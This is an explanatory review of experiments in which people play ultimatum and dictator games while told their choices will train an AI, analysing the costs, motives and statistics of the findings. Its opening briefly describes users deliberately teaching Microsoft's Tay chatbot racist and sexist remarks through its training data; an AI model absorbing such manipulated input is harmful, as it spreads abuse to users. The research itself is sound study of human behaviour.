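# Whether people give up money to shape how an AI system will behave

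## The ultimatum game and the price of a rejection

Many AI systems learn from records of what people do. These can include the videos people watch or the messages they send to a chatbot. People who know this may change their behavior. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that joined Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations there. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist remarks, and it was offline within 16 hours.

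Corrupting Tay cost its users nothing, but in recent years a few groups of researchers have studied whether people will give up money now to change how an AI behaves later. Their participants play short games about dividing a sum of money, and the researchers tell some of them that an AI will learn from their choices. An AI system's *training signal* is the record of choices from which it learns how to behave. If participants choose differently once they know about the AI, the training signal no longer reflects how they would ordinarily behave.

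The researchers took their two main games, the ultimatum game and the dictator game, from experimental economics. Both games are far older than the question about AI, and the way people play them surprised economists. Readers need to know how people ordinarily play before they can judge any effect of an AI.

### The two games

The ultimatum game has two players and a sum of money, say $10. One player, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. Suppose the proposer offers $3. If the responder accepts, the responder gets $3 and the proposer gets $7. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The players cannot negotiate, and there is no second offer.

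In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide the $10, and the other cannot reject the split. A dictator who gives $3 therefore keeps $7.

In either game, a *sacrifice* is the amount a person gives up by not making the choice that would earn them the most in that round. A responder who rejects $3 sacrifices $3, and one who rejects $1 sacrifices $1, so the lowest offers are the cheapest to reject. A dictator who gives away $3 also sacrifices $3, since keeping everything would have earned the most, but the other player receives that money. When a responder rejects $3, the proposer also loses the other $7, and nobody is better off within that round.

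A responder who cared only about money in the current round would accept any positive offer, because a little is more than nothing. A proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount the rules allow. In the dictator game, the same kind of player would give nothing.

### How people play

People play neither game this way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers, where the median sum to be divided was $10. Proposers offered 40.4 percent of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of the offers. Most responders turn down offers of 20 percent or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis of both games. Wei, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, put the usual threshold for rejection at about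 30 percent.

The 16 percent rejection rate is low largely because proposers seldom make low offers. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) gathered 875 offers from earlier experiments. Of these, 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Researchers who set the offers themselves and include many low ones, as Treiman and colleagues did, should expect a rejection rate far above 16 percent, with or without an AI.

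*Social preferences across different populations* estimates that dictators give 30.6 percent on average, while proposers in the ultimatum game offer 42.6 percent. Some of the proposers' apparent generosity is therefore probably caution about being rejected. The gap varies by country. In the most developed economies in the data, dictators are predicted to give about 21 percent and proposers to offer about 38 percent, while in the least developed the two figures are close.

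Rejection rates also depend on how the experiment is run. Some researchers ask responders in advance for the lowest offer they would accept, called the *minimum acceptable offer*, instead of showing them a single offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher with this method. They also found more rejections in Asia than in the United States for comparable offers.

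Raising the sum at stake also reduces rejections, but modest increases have little effect. In the same pooled data, enlarging the sum by roughly half reduced rejections only as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. Very large sums do have an effect. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports an experiment in Northeast India with 916 participants and sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Responders became less likely to reject low offers as the sum grew.

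Some rejections cost less than they seem to. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, 101 students responded to splits of 30 yuan and accepted only half of those that left them with less than the proposer. The students knew that the computer would pay them for one round drawn from those they had accepted, so rejecting a poor offer took it out of the draw and could raise their expected payment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people dislike such splits, but weak evidence of how much they would pay to refuse them.

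### A formula for the lowest acceptable offer

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple explanation for rejections. Some people dislike unequal outcomes, and they dislike them more when they are the ones who come off worse. For two players, a person's satisfaction with an outcome is

own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which oneself is ahead).

Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. The number α measures how much being behind bothers a person, and β measures how much being ahead does. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1.

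Take an offer of x dollars out of 10, with x below 5. If the responder accepts, she has x and the proposer has 10 − x, so she is behind by 10 − 2x. If she rejects, both have nothing, which is a poor outcome but an equal one, worth zero. She accepts when

x − α(10 − 2x) ≥ 0,

and solving for x gives her minimum acceptable offer:

10α / (1 + 2α).

With α = 0, the minimum offer she accepts is zero, and she behaves like the money-maximiser. With α = 0.5, the minimum is $2.50. As α grows, it rises towards $5 without reaching it. She always accepts offers of $5 or more because, when β is below 1, being ahead is never worse for her than having nothing.

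The same result can be expressed as a price. Rejecting $2 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so the proposer loses $4 for each dollar she gives up. If she rejects $4, the proposer loses only $1.50 per dollar. A person with α = 0.5 will pay a dollar if it takes at least $3 from someone who is ahead of her, which is exactly the rate at an offer of $2.50.

To fit the known results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the population has four types, with α = 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent, and 4 for 10 percent. They acknowledge that this distribution is rough. Applied to whole-dollar offers out of $10, it implies that 70 percent of responders reject $1 or $2, 40 percent reject $3, 10 percent reject $4, and nobody rejects $5 or $6. If every offer from $1 to $6 were equally common, responders would reject nearly a third of them, about twice the average rejection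 rate in the pooled experiments.

The formula has known weaknesses. It sets the minimum acceptable offer at the same fraction of any sum, but people reject offers less often when the stakes are very high. It also does not allow for error or whim. It predicts that no one will reject a split that gives them at least as much as the proposer, but the students in the experiment by Wei and colleagues turned down about 7 percent of such splits.

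Researchers also disagree about the feeling behind a rejection. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, supposes that people become angry when others fail to show a minimal level of altruism, and he argues that his account requires more plausible parameter values than Fehr and Schmidt's. He has the responder reacting to what the offer reveals about the proposer, whereas they have the responder reacting to the unequal split itself. The difference matters for machines because it is not obvious that anyone expects altruism from an AI. In both accounts, people reject low offers with no thought of the future, which is the important point for measuring whether people pay to influence an AI. Fehr and Schmidt's account has the advantage that one can calculate with it.

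### Adding an AI that learns

Now suppose that an AI will learn from the responder's choice. A rejection may teach it that low offers fail, while an acceptance may teach it that they work. Let S be the value, in dollars, that the responder places on the first lesson over the second. Fehr and Schmidt have no such term, but it fits easily into their formula. Rejecting is now worth S instead of zero, so the responder accepts when

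x − α(10 − 2x) ≥ S,

and her minimum acceptable offer becomes

(10α + S) / (1 + 2α).

For a responder with α = 0.5, the minimum acceptable offer is $2.50 when S = 0 and $3.00 when S = 1. The value of the lesson rises by a dollar but the minimum rises by only 50 cents, because a better offer both adds to her own payoff and narrows the gap between her payoff and the proposer's. The more people mind inequality, the less a given S raises their minimum, as the table shows for Fehr and Schmidt's four types.

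| α | Assumed share of people | Minimum when S = 0 | Minimum when S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.5 | 30% | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| 1 | 30% | $3.33 | $3.67 |
| 4 | 10% | $4.44 | $4.56 |

When researchers show people one offer at a time, they see only whether each offer is accepted or rejected, not the person's minimum. The offers are often in whole dollars, so many changes in the minimum don't affect any response. A responder whose minimum rises from $3.33 to $3.67 still rejects $3 and accepts $4. If S were just over $1 for everybody, rejections of $1 would rise from 70 to 100 percent and rejections of $3 from 40 to 70 percent, but rejections of $2 and $4 would not change. Minimums in real populations are more varied than these four types, so the actual pattern would be smoother. Still, if rejections don't change at a particular offer, that does not show that people place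 no value on teaching the AI.

S may also differ between offers. Rejecting an even split might teach the AI that even splits are unwelcome, which few responders would want. People who want a fairer AI will therefore probably reject more low offers and treat fair ones much as before.

The central difficulty in this line of research is that a rejection can influence an AI without being meant to. Suppose a participant who knows that an AI is learning rejects an offer of $2. She gives up $2, and her rejection enters the training signal, but with α = 0.5 she would have rejected the offer anyway. On Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, so would 70 percent of people. Her choice can show an effect of the AI's learning only if the offer falls between her old minimum and her new one, here from $2.50 up to $3.00, and nobody can observe both minimums in the same person at the same moment.

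Researchers can compare a group that is told an AI is being trained on its choices (the *training condition*) with a group that is told nothing about training (the *control condition*). Only a higher rejection rate in the training condition counts as evidence of an effect. Rejection rates vary with the region, the stakes and the method of asking, so a rate from an older study can't serve as the baseline. Both groups have to come from the same pool of people and face the same offers for the same pay.

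A clear rise over the control condition does not establish that S is above zero, because being told about an AI could also make people think harder about fairness, which would raise α. Increasing α from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts the minimum from $2.50 to $3.00, just as S = 1 does, even in someone who has given no thought to what the AI will do later. Separating the two explanations requires further control groups.

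### What goes into S

If S is above zero, it can still stand for quite different wishes. A simple way to take it apart is

S = p × (g + w × h).

Here p is the responder's estimate of the chance that her choice changes what the AI does. If it does, she gains g and other people gain h. The weight she gives a dollar for someone else, relative to a dollar for herself, is w.

A responder has a *strategic motive* when she changes her choices now so that she will earn more from the AI later. This motive comes from g in the formula and requires no concern for fairness. A person with α = 0 and w = 0 would accept every positive offer in an ordinary round, but she would reject a bad offer from an AI she expected to meet again if the later gain was large and likely enough. A responder has a *prosocial motive*, which comes from w × h, when she changes her choices now so that the AI will later treat other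 people better.

The two motives can produce the same behaviour. Say p is one quarter. A responder who expects to earn $4 more in later games, and who ignores everyone else, has S = 1. So does a responder who will never meet the AI again but expects other people to gain $8, and who values their dollars at half of her own. If both have α = 0.5, both insist on $3.00, so they accept and reject the same offers. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change g or h, for example by telling some participants that only other people will face the AI, and see whether the rejections change.

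The number p is harder to estimate, because it is mainly a matter of what the participant believes. It depends on how many other people she thinks are training the same AI and on how she imagines the AI uses the data, which Treiman and colleagues did not tell their participants. Someone who believes that her choices are a tiny part of the training data should set p close to zero, and S then shrinks with it, however much she or others stand to gain. But the sacrifice needed to send a signal can also be small. Treiman and colleagues paid out 5 percent of one randomly drawn round, so rejecting $3 cost a participant at most 15 cents. At that price, even a faint hope of changing the AI could be enough to change a participant's decision.

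## Rejecting more offers when an AI is learning

In 2023, Treiman and colleagues published two experiments comparing a training condition with a control condition that had the same offers and pay. All three researchers work at Washington University in St. Louis. Lauren Treiman was a graduate student in the lab of Wouter Kool, who studies how people make decisions. She had also worked with Chien-Ju Ho and brought the two men together, according to TRIADS, the university's data-science institute, which helped fund the research.

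### One session

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for money. A session lasted about six minutes and paid $8.50 an hour plus a bonus. Everyone read the rules of the ultimatum game and learned that they could return for a follow-up session within the next few weeks. People in the training condition also read that their responses would train an AI they would encounter at the follow-up.

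Each participant then played 24 rounds as the responder, each for a split of $10. In 12 rounds the screen presented the proposer as an AI, and in the other 12 as a human participant from a separate experiment. Offers ran from $1 to $6 in random order, and each amount came up twice from each kind of proposer. Treiman and colleagues call offers of $1 to $3 unfair and $4 to $6 fair, so half of the offers counted as unfair.

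Each round began with a cross on the screen for three quarters of a second. An icon then showed for two seconds whether the proposer was an AI or a human. The offer appeared next as a line of text, such as "I get $6 and you get $4". After two more seconds, the participant could press one key to accept or another to reject, with no time limit. In the training condition, a picture of a webcam captioned "Offer used to train AI" appeared beside the proposer's icon, and the webcam stayed in a corner of the screen while the participant decided. The control group saw no webcam, which is a weakness of the design because a camera may make people feel watched.

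The researchers had fixed the mix of offers in advance, so rejecting $2 in one round did not bring a better offer in the next. Participants never saw their training of the AI take effect, and any benefit from it could come only at the follow-up or later. The caption appeared in every round, including those with a human proposer, so someone who wanted to teach the AI could do so just as well by rejecting a person's offer as by rejecting the AI's.

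The bonus was 5 percent of what the participant had earned in one of the 24 rounds, drawn at random. Unlike in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a rejected round stayed in the draw and paid nothing, so rejecting an offer could reduce the participant's bonus. The researchers told participants that the follow-up would pay 15 percent, to encourage them to come back.

### Experiment 1

Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people for the first experiment and excluded four who saw both versions of the study because they refreshed the web page. Of the rest, 110 had been randomly assigned to the training condition and 103 to the control condition. The researchers registered their plan before they began.

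People in the training condition rejected more of the unfair offers than the other group did (t = 2.62, p = 0.01). The two groups did not differ detectably on fair offers (t = −0.55, p = 0.58). The t statistic is the difference between two groups divided by the standard error of that difference. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are unusual when there is no true difference between the groups.

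The evidence is weaker when all offers are considered together. The overall acceptance rate was significantly lower in the training condition in one of the two statistical analyses (p = 0.04), but the other just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.064). In both analyses, people who were training an AI responded more strongly to the size of the offer, as one would expect if they wanted a fairer AI. If the announcement had merely made participants contrary or careless, they would probably have rejected more fair offers as well.

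Treiman and colleagues show the acceptance rates in charts but give no percentages in the text, so the size of the effect is easiest to estimate from the published t statistic and group sizes. Multiplying 2.62 by √(1/110 + 1/103) gives about 0.36, which means the two groups' acceptance rates for unfair offers differed by about 0.36 standard deviations. If the rates followed a bell curve, the typical person in the training condition would reject more unfair offers than about 64 percent of the control group.

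The same number limits how large the effect could be in actual offers. Participants' acceptance rates lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't be much more than 0.5. The gap between the groups was therefore at most about 18 percentage points, or roughly two of the 12 unfair offers each person saw.

### What the extra rejections cost

The average offer was $3.50, so a participant who accepted everything could expect a bonus of 17.5 cents. One who rejected every unfair offer and accepted the rest would average $2.50 per round, for an expected bonus of 12.5 cents. Rejecting unfair offers therefore cost a participant at most 5 cents in expectation, while six minutes of work at the basic rate paid about 85 cents.

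Even 5 cents overstates what people paid to train the AI, because responders reject many low offers anyway. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assume, the average responder rejects 60 percent of these unfair offers with no AI involved, which costs her 2.75 cents. That leaves 2.25 cents that she could give up to train the AI. The effect measured in Experiment 1 suggests an even smaller amount, since two extra rejections, spread evenly over offers of $1, $2 and $3, cost a little under 1 cent.

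A WashU news article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, said that fairness cost participants a "few bucks". That was impossible in the 2023 experiments, where the most anyone could earn as a bonus in the session was 30 cents, for accepting $6 in the round that the computer drew. The article describes a larger set of experiments that the team published in 2024, so its figure could be right only if those paid many times more. Treiman and colleagues give the maximum reward as 15 cents, which is correct for unfair offers but not for the whole game.

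S, the value a responder places on teaching the AI that low offers fail, is measured in game dollars, which were worth very little real money. Each game dollar had a 1 in 24 chance of paying 5 cents, so before the draw it was worth about a fifth of a cent. A responder with S = 1 therefore valued the lesson from one rejection at about a fifth of a cent, so even someone who cared very little about the AI could have an S that high.

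A selfish participant could also have seen the training as a good investment, because each dollar would be worth three times as much at the follow-up. Suppose she gave up the full 5 cents in the first session by rejecting every unfair offer. If the follow-up also paid for one round, she would get her money back once her average accepted offer was 33 cents higher, for example $3.83 instead of $3.50. If she made only two extra rejections, a rise of 6 cents would be enough.

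She would also have to consider the chance that her choices had any effect. If the AI went from this mix of offers to offering $5 every time, her expected bonus at the follow-up would rise by 22.5 cents. Rejecting every unfair offer would be worth it if she put the chance of causing that change above 22 percent. For two extra rejections, a 4 percent chance would be enough. These figures assume that she returns for the follow-up and would accept every offer there, but they show that a strategic motive could explain the whole result of Experiment 1, without any concern for fairness or for other people.

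People may not actually make such calculations. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports that participants kept rejecting unfair offers even when accepting them would have paid more both immediately and later. In the 2023 paper, the researchers took the strategic explanation seriously and designed a second experiment around it.

### Training an AI that only other people will meet

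For Experiment 2, Treiman and colleagues recruited 339 people and dropped three, again for seeing more than one version. They assigned 127 to train an AI for themselves, under the same instructions as the training condition of Experiment 1. Another 107 trained an AI for others. These participants read that they would never meet the AI trained on their choices, but that other participants would face it in a follow-up session. The control group had 101 people and heard nothing about training. (The three groups add up to 335, one fewer than should have remained.)

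Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and by a wider margin than in Experiment 1. The table compares the groups in both experiments. A positive number means the group named first rejected more offers. The standardised differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published t values and group sizes.

| Comparison | Unfair offers: t | Unfair offers: standardised difference | Fair offers: t | Fair offers: standardised difference |
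|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: training and control | 2.62 | 0.36 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Experiment 2: training for self and control | 4.67 | 0.62 | 3.55 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2: training for others and control | 4.99 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 0.29 |
| Experiment 2: training for self and training for others | −0.39 | −0.05 | 1.34 | 0.18 |

A difference of 0.62 or 0.69 is fairly large for a change in instructions and a picture on the screen. By the same reasoning as before, it amounts to at most about four extra rejections among the 12 unfair offers. If participants spread these evenly over the three amounts, the extra rejections cost them less than 2 cents.

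The people who trained an AI for themselves in Experiment 2 did so under exactly the same conditions as in Experiment 1, so each result can be checked against the other. For unfair offers, the estimates are 0.36 and 0.62 standard deviations, and chance could easily produce that gap with about a hundred people per group. Their average, about half a standard deviation, is probably a better guide than either estimate alone.

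The results for fair offers were less consistent between the two experiments. Training made no detectable difference to how often people rejected them in Experiment 1, but in Experiment 2 both training groups rejected more of them than the control group did. For people training an AI for themselves, the estimate rose from −0.08 to 0.47, a change that would seldom arise by chance between two runs of the same comparison. Treiman and colleagues trace the change to offers of $4, which the control group accepted more often than either training group did. Acceptance of $5 and $6 offers did not differ between groups. The researchers do not explain why $4 offers mattered in only one of the experiments.

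The researchers classified an offer of $4 as fair, but it leaves the responder $2 behind the proposer, so someone who wants an AI that splits money evenly has a reason to reject it. Under the formula for the minimum acceptable offer, rejecting $4 requires a higher S than rejecting $3. A responder with α = 0.5 rejects $3 once S passes $1 and $4 once S passes $3. A responder with α = 1 rejects $3 even with no AI involved, and rejects $4 once S passes $2. The drop in acceptance at $4 therefore suggests that some participants in Experiment 2 valued teaching the AI more than could be inferred from rejections of lower offers alone. Even so, $2 of S is worth less than half a cent at the stakes in this game.

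### Whether personal benefit made a difference

The most important comparison in Experiment 2 is between people who trained an AI for others and the control group. The people training the AI could not gain from it, but they still gave up money, if only a cent or two, by rejecting unfair offers. Direct self-interest can't explain that, although dictator game experiments have found the opposite behavior when only other people stood to benefit.

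Treiman and colleagues describe the two training groups as rejecting unfair offers at the same rate, but they showed only that they found no statistical difference between them. The estimated difference is −0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.31 to 0.21. At the upper end, people who expected to meet the AI themselves would have rejected more unfair offers by 0.21 standard deviations, about a third of the training effect in their group, while at the lower end, people who trained the AI for others would have reacted more strongly.

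With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, and it would often have missed smaller ones. Narrowing the confidence interval to 0.1 standard deviations on either side would have required about 770 people in each group.

Whole-dollar offers make the comparison even less sensitive. If both groups were made up of Fehr and Schmidt's four types of people, with S = 1.1 in one group and S = 1.9 in the other, they would accept and reject exactly the same offers, even though the second group values the lesson far more. This is because no type's minimum acceptable offer crosses a whole-dollar amount as S rises from 1.1 to 1.9. Real people's minimums vary more, so some of the difference would show, but the game would still understate it.

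Equal rejection rates would not prove that the two groups had the same motive, since a strategic motive and a prosocial one can produce the same S. Many participants could face the AI, so someone who cares only a little about each of them might value teaching it as highly as someone who expects to profit herself.

The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. Personal benefit was not necessary for the effect and did not add much to it, but it may have added something, and it may have been the main motive for some participants who expected to benefit.

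### Training as an exchange of favours

Treiman and colleagues give another reason the result may not show concern for others. Participants may have trained an AI for other people because they assumed other people were training one for them. If everyone does this, everyone faces a fairer AI at the follow-up, when the pay is three times as high.

Such an exchange would be odd because each participant's rejections would improve only the AI that others face. Suppose that 100 people each train an AI that only the other participants will meet. If everyone rejects the unfair offers, each person gives up at most 5 cents and may gain considerably more later. But a purely selfish participant would do best by accepting every offer and leaving the training to the rest. The participants also played anonymously and could not reward those who joined in or punish those who didn't.

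Reciprocity could still influence people here. A participant may reject unfair offers because she feels she owes it to strangers who are probably doing the same for her. She may also reason that other people think much as she does, so if she rejects unfair offers, they probably will too. Such a motive is less generous than plain concern for others, since it depends on expecting something in return, but it is not strictly strategic, because her choices don't affect whether she gets it.

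To test whether reciprocity explains the extra rejections, Treiman and colleagues propose having participants complete the experiment only once, so that nobody could later benefit from what others had taught the AI. If the extra rejections disappeared, reciprocity would be the likely reason for them in the original experiments. If they remained, the researchers would conclude that people genuinely want the AI to treat others fairly.

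The first half of that reasoning is stronger than the second. Extra rejections in a one-off session would rule out an exchange of favours, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that mentioning AI training makes people think harder about fairness in general. According to WashU, the researchers did not ask participants why they rejected offers. Asking might have helped a little, though people are not always reliable about their own motives.

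### AI and human proposers

Participants in both experiments received half of their offers from an AI and half from a human, and the type of proposer made no clear difference. In Experiment 1, its effect narrowly missed statistical significance in one analysis (p = 0.051) and was far from it in the other (p = 0.18). In Experiment 2, the effect was not significant in either analysis (p = 0.52 and 0.91). The size of the offer mattered equally with both kinds of proposer.

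This is surprising because most of the earlier studies that Treiman and colleagues review found that people accept more unfair offers from a computer than from a person, and only one found the reverse. More recent work described in BlueSky Education's *People act more rationally when interacting with AI, new research finds* also found that people were more willing to accept 10 cents out of a dollar from an AI than from a human.

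Treiman and colleagues suggest that their human proposers may not have seemed human enough to participants, who saw only the outline of a head. In one earlier study, participants sat across from an actor. A low offer from an anonymous outline may not provoke as much anger as one from a visible person. The researchers also note that people may be less engaged online than in a laboratory, although their participants were engaged enough to react to the size of the offers and to what they were told about training.

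The lack of a difference between human and AI proposers also bears on why people rejected offers in the training condition. Suppose a participant wants to help the people who will meet the AI later. No person loses the other $8 if she rejects a $2 offer from an AI, but another participant loses $8 of the game's money if she rejects the same offer from a human. Someone who weighed everyone's interests should therefore be more reluctant to train the AI by rejecting a human's offer. The proposer's identity would not matter to a participant who thought only about the training signal, because the caption told her that every response counted.

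Comparing the training effect in rounds with an AI proposer to the effect in rounds with a human proposer would help separate these possibilities. Treiman and colleagues report how the type of proposer affected acceptance overall and whether it changed people's sensitivity to the offer, but they don't report this comparison. Participants may also have doubted that the outline represented a real person, in which case they would have had no one to spare.

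### The later experiments

A year after the first paper, the same team published a longer series of five experiments with the ultimatum game, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. As before, participants received offers from humans or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI proposer. Across the five experiments, people changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit directly. They kept behaving this way in a later session, after the researchers had told them the training was over.

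According to WashU, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants. If the samples do not overlap, the total would be between 1,000 and 1,500 people, far more than the 548 in the two 2023 experiments.

The 2023 and 2024 experiments may well overlap. Both compare people told about training with people not told, and training that brings a personal benefit with training that doesn't. The 2023 researchers also invited participants to a follow-up session, but left its results out of the paper because they weren't relevant to its questions. Second sessions are central to the 2024 paper, so it would have been natural to publish the missing results there. The sample sizes are weaker evidence of overlap, because Experiment 1, with 213 people, fits the university's description of the series, but Experiment 2, with 335, is rather too large.

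The two papers may report some of the same experiments, so they can't yet be counted as seven separate ones. If the 2024 series includes both of the earlier experiments, the team had run five by then, three of them new. Even three new experiments with the same result make it unlikely that the 2023 finding was a fluke, particularly since the first estimate was modest, with a p-value of 0.01. But all of this evidence comes from one team and one game, so any fault in the shared design would affect every experiment. For instance, the 2023 experiments all paid very small sums, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently when more is at stake.

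The team's most recent paper, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), shows a limit to how widely the effect applies. It starts from privacy rules that increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and ask for consent. In the first of its two experiments, some participants could choose whether to let their responses train an AI and whether to read how their data would train it for future participants. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information.

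People who agreed without reading behaved much like people who didn't know about any training, while those who did read rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, the researchers compared a brief disclosure with a detailed one and found that reading times and changes in behaviour were similar. As of June 2026, the publication list of Kool's laboratory, the CDM Lab, still listed the paper as submitted.

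The difference between readers and non-readers suggests that knowing about the training has little effect unless people also think about what it means. Participants in the 2023 experiments could hardly avoid thinking about it, because the instructions told them about the AI and a caption reminded them in each of the 24 rounds. Someone who clicks through a consent form for a shopping site or a chatbot is prompted much less, so the standardised differences of 0.36 to 0.69 are probably too high for a population in which most people don't read the form.

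However, the readers chose to read the information, and people who want to know how an AI will use their data may also mind unfair offers more. Part of the gap could therefore have existed before they read it. Researchers could separate this part from the effect of reading by giving the information to a random half of those who ask for it and comparing how often the two halves reject unfair offers.

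## Own exposure and individual influence in dictator games

Two dictator game experiments seem to contradict the finding that people will pay to train an AI for strangers. Victor Klockmann and Alicia von Schenk, economists at Goethe University Frankfurt, ran them in the summer of 2020 with Marie Claire Villeval of the University of Lyon. In the first, participants behaved the same whether or not they knew that their choices would also train an AI for a later group, unless the AI's decisions could hurt them too. In the second, participants became more selfish when other people supplied part of the training data.

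### Thirty choices for the dictator and one for the AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) describes the first experiment. The researchers recruited 322 students for online sessions of about 45 minutes. Every student first completed the same five tedious search tasks, so that both members of a pair would have an equal claim to the money. The researchers then paired the students at random and made one student in each pair the dictator and the other the receiver.

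These dictators chose 30 times between two fixed splits, X and Y, instead of dividing a sum as they liked. X never gave the dictator less than Y did. In one game, X gave the dictator €9.80 and the receiver €1.70, while Y gave the dictator €7.60 and the receiver €4.90. A dictator who chose Y in that game gave up €2.20 so that the receiver would get €3.20 more.

In 18 of the 30 games, the dictator did better under X and the receiver did better under Y. These conflict games used six prices, each in three games: one where the dictator was ahead under both options, one where the dictator was behind under both, and one where the choice decided who came out ahead.

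| Dictator gives up | Receiver gains | Change in the pair's total |
|---|---|---|
| €0.40 | €3.80 | +€3.40 |
| €0.80 | €3.80 | +€3.00 |
| €1.40 | €3.60 | +€2.20 |
| €2.20 | €3.20 | +€1.00 |
| €2.80 | €2.80 | none |
| €3.60 | €1.20 | −€2.40 |

In six of the other 12 games, X was better for both players. In three, Y cost the dictator money and gave the receiver nothing. In the last three, Y helped the receiver at no cost to the dictator.

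The AI was a random forest, a standard method for predicting which of two categories something belongs to. It builds several decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and predicts by majority vote. The researchers trained ten trees to imitate each dictator's 30 choices, using the four payoffs in each game and the sum and difference of the payoffs in each option. The forest then predicted what the dictator would choose in a 31st game, and the researchers paid the pair accordingly. When the researchers held back six of each dictator's choices as a test, the forest predicted 82 percent of them correctly, compared with about two thirds for always guessing X.

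The students knew all this before they began, and they had to answer questions about the rules correctly to continue. Each pair received the payoffs from one of the dictator's 30 choices, drawn at random, plus those from the AI's choice, so the AI's single choice counted as much as the dictator's 30 combined. A dictator who chose Y in every conflict game gave up €1.12 in expected pay from the first 30 rounds alone. In the ultimatum game of Treiman and colleagues, rejecting every unfair offer cost 5 cents.

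### Training an AI for a later pair

Klockmann and colleagues divided the 161 dictators among five groups. All five trained an AI, so none was a control group of the kind used in the ultimatum experiments.

- **Baseline:** the AI decided only for the dictator's own pair.
- **Externality:** the dictator's choices also supplied half of the data for an AI that would decide for a successor pair in the following days. The successor pair's own dictator supplied the other half. None of this affected the first dictator's pay.
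- **Offspring:** as in Externality, but the first dictator also received half of whatever the AI gave the successor dictator, and the first receiver half of what it gave the successor receiver.
- **Offspring Switch:** as in Offspring, but with a 50 percent chance that the first dictator and receiver would swap these later payments.
- **Switch:** there was no successor pair, but the dictator and receiver had a 50 percent chance of swapping the payoffs from the AI's decision in their own 31st game.

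The table shows how often dictators chose the selfish option. The last two columns give the researchers' estimates of the weight a typical dictator put on the receiver's money. A weight of 0 means the dictator cared only about their own money, 0.5 means they valued both players' money equally, and a negative weight means they would pay to make the receiver worse off.

| Group | Dictators | X, all games | X, conflict games | Weight on receiver when behind | Weight on receiver when ahead |
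|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Externality | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Offspring | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% | −0.04 | 0.34 |
| Offspring Switch | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Switch | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% | 0.12 | 0.49 |

Knowing about the successor pair made no detectable difference (p = 0.71 in the conflict games). Giving dictators a share of the successor dictator's earnings, and so a second reason to teach the AI selfishness, also made no detectable difference. However, the comparison between Baseline and Externality is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 percentage points less selfish to 15 points more.

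The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points. Their calculation used a binomial distribution, which seems to have understated how much people differ. Among Baseline dictators, the share of selfish choices had a standard deviation of about 17 points, twice what 30 draws from a binomial distribution would give. With that much variation, groups of 34 have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points and will often miss smaller ones.

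The possible swap of later payments had a much larger effect. In the conflict games, dictators in Offspring Switch chose X 25 percentage points less often than those in Offspring (p < 0.001), a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also took longer to make each choice (13.9 seconds against 9.9), though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

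Klockmann and colleagues are only partly right to describe the new choices as more egalitarian. The share of selfish choices fell from 58 percent in Offspring to 46 percent in Offspring Switch when Y was the more equal option. But it also fell, from 82 to 68 percent, when Y was the less equal option, so dictators were often giving money to someone who was already ahead of them. The pair's total mattered more than equality. Where Y raised the total, selfish choices fell from 56 to 27 percent, and where X raised it, dictators in both groups chose X more than 90 percent of the time.

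### Whether self-interest explains the change

A dictator who may end up with the receiver's payment has a selfish reason to teach the AI generosity. Klockmann and colleagues worked out how strong that reason is for a dictator who cares only about her own money and expects the AI to repeat each of her choices. In Switch, half of the AI's payment may come from the receiver's side, and she should choose Y whenever the receiver gains more than three times what it costs her. This happens only at the two lowest prices, so she would choose X in 67 percent of the conflict games. In Offspring Switch, the swap affects only a smaller, later payment. She should then choose Y only if the receiver gains more than nine times what it costs her. This happens only at the lowest price, so she would choose X in 83 percent of the conflict games.

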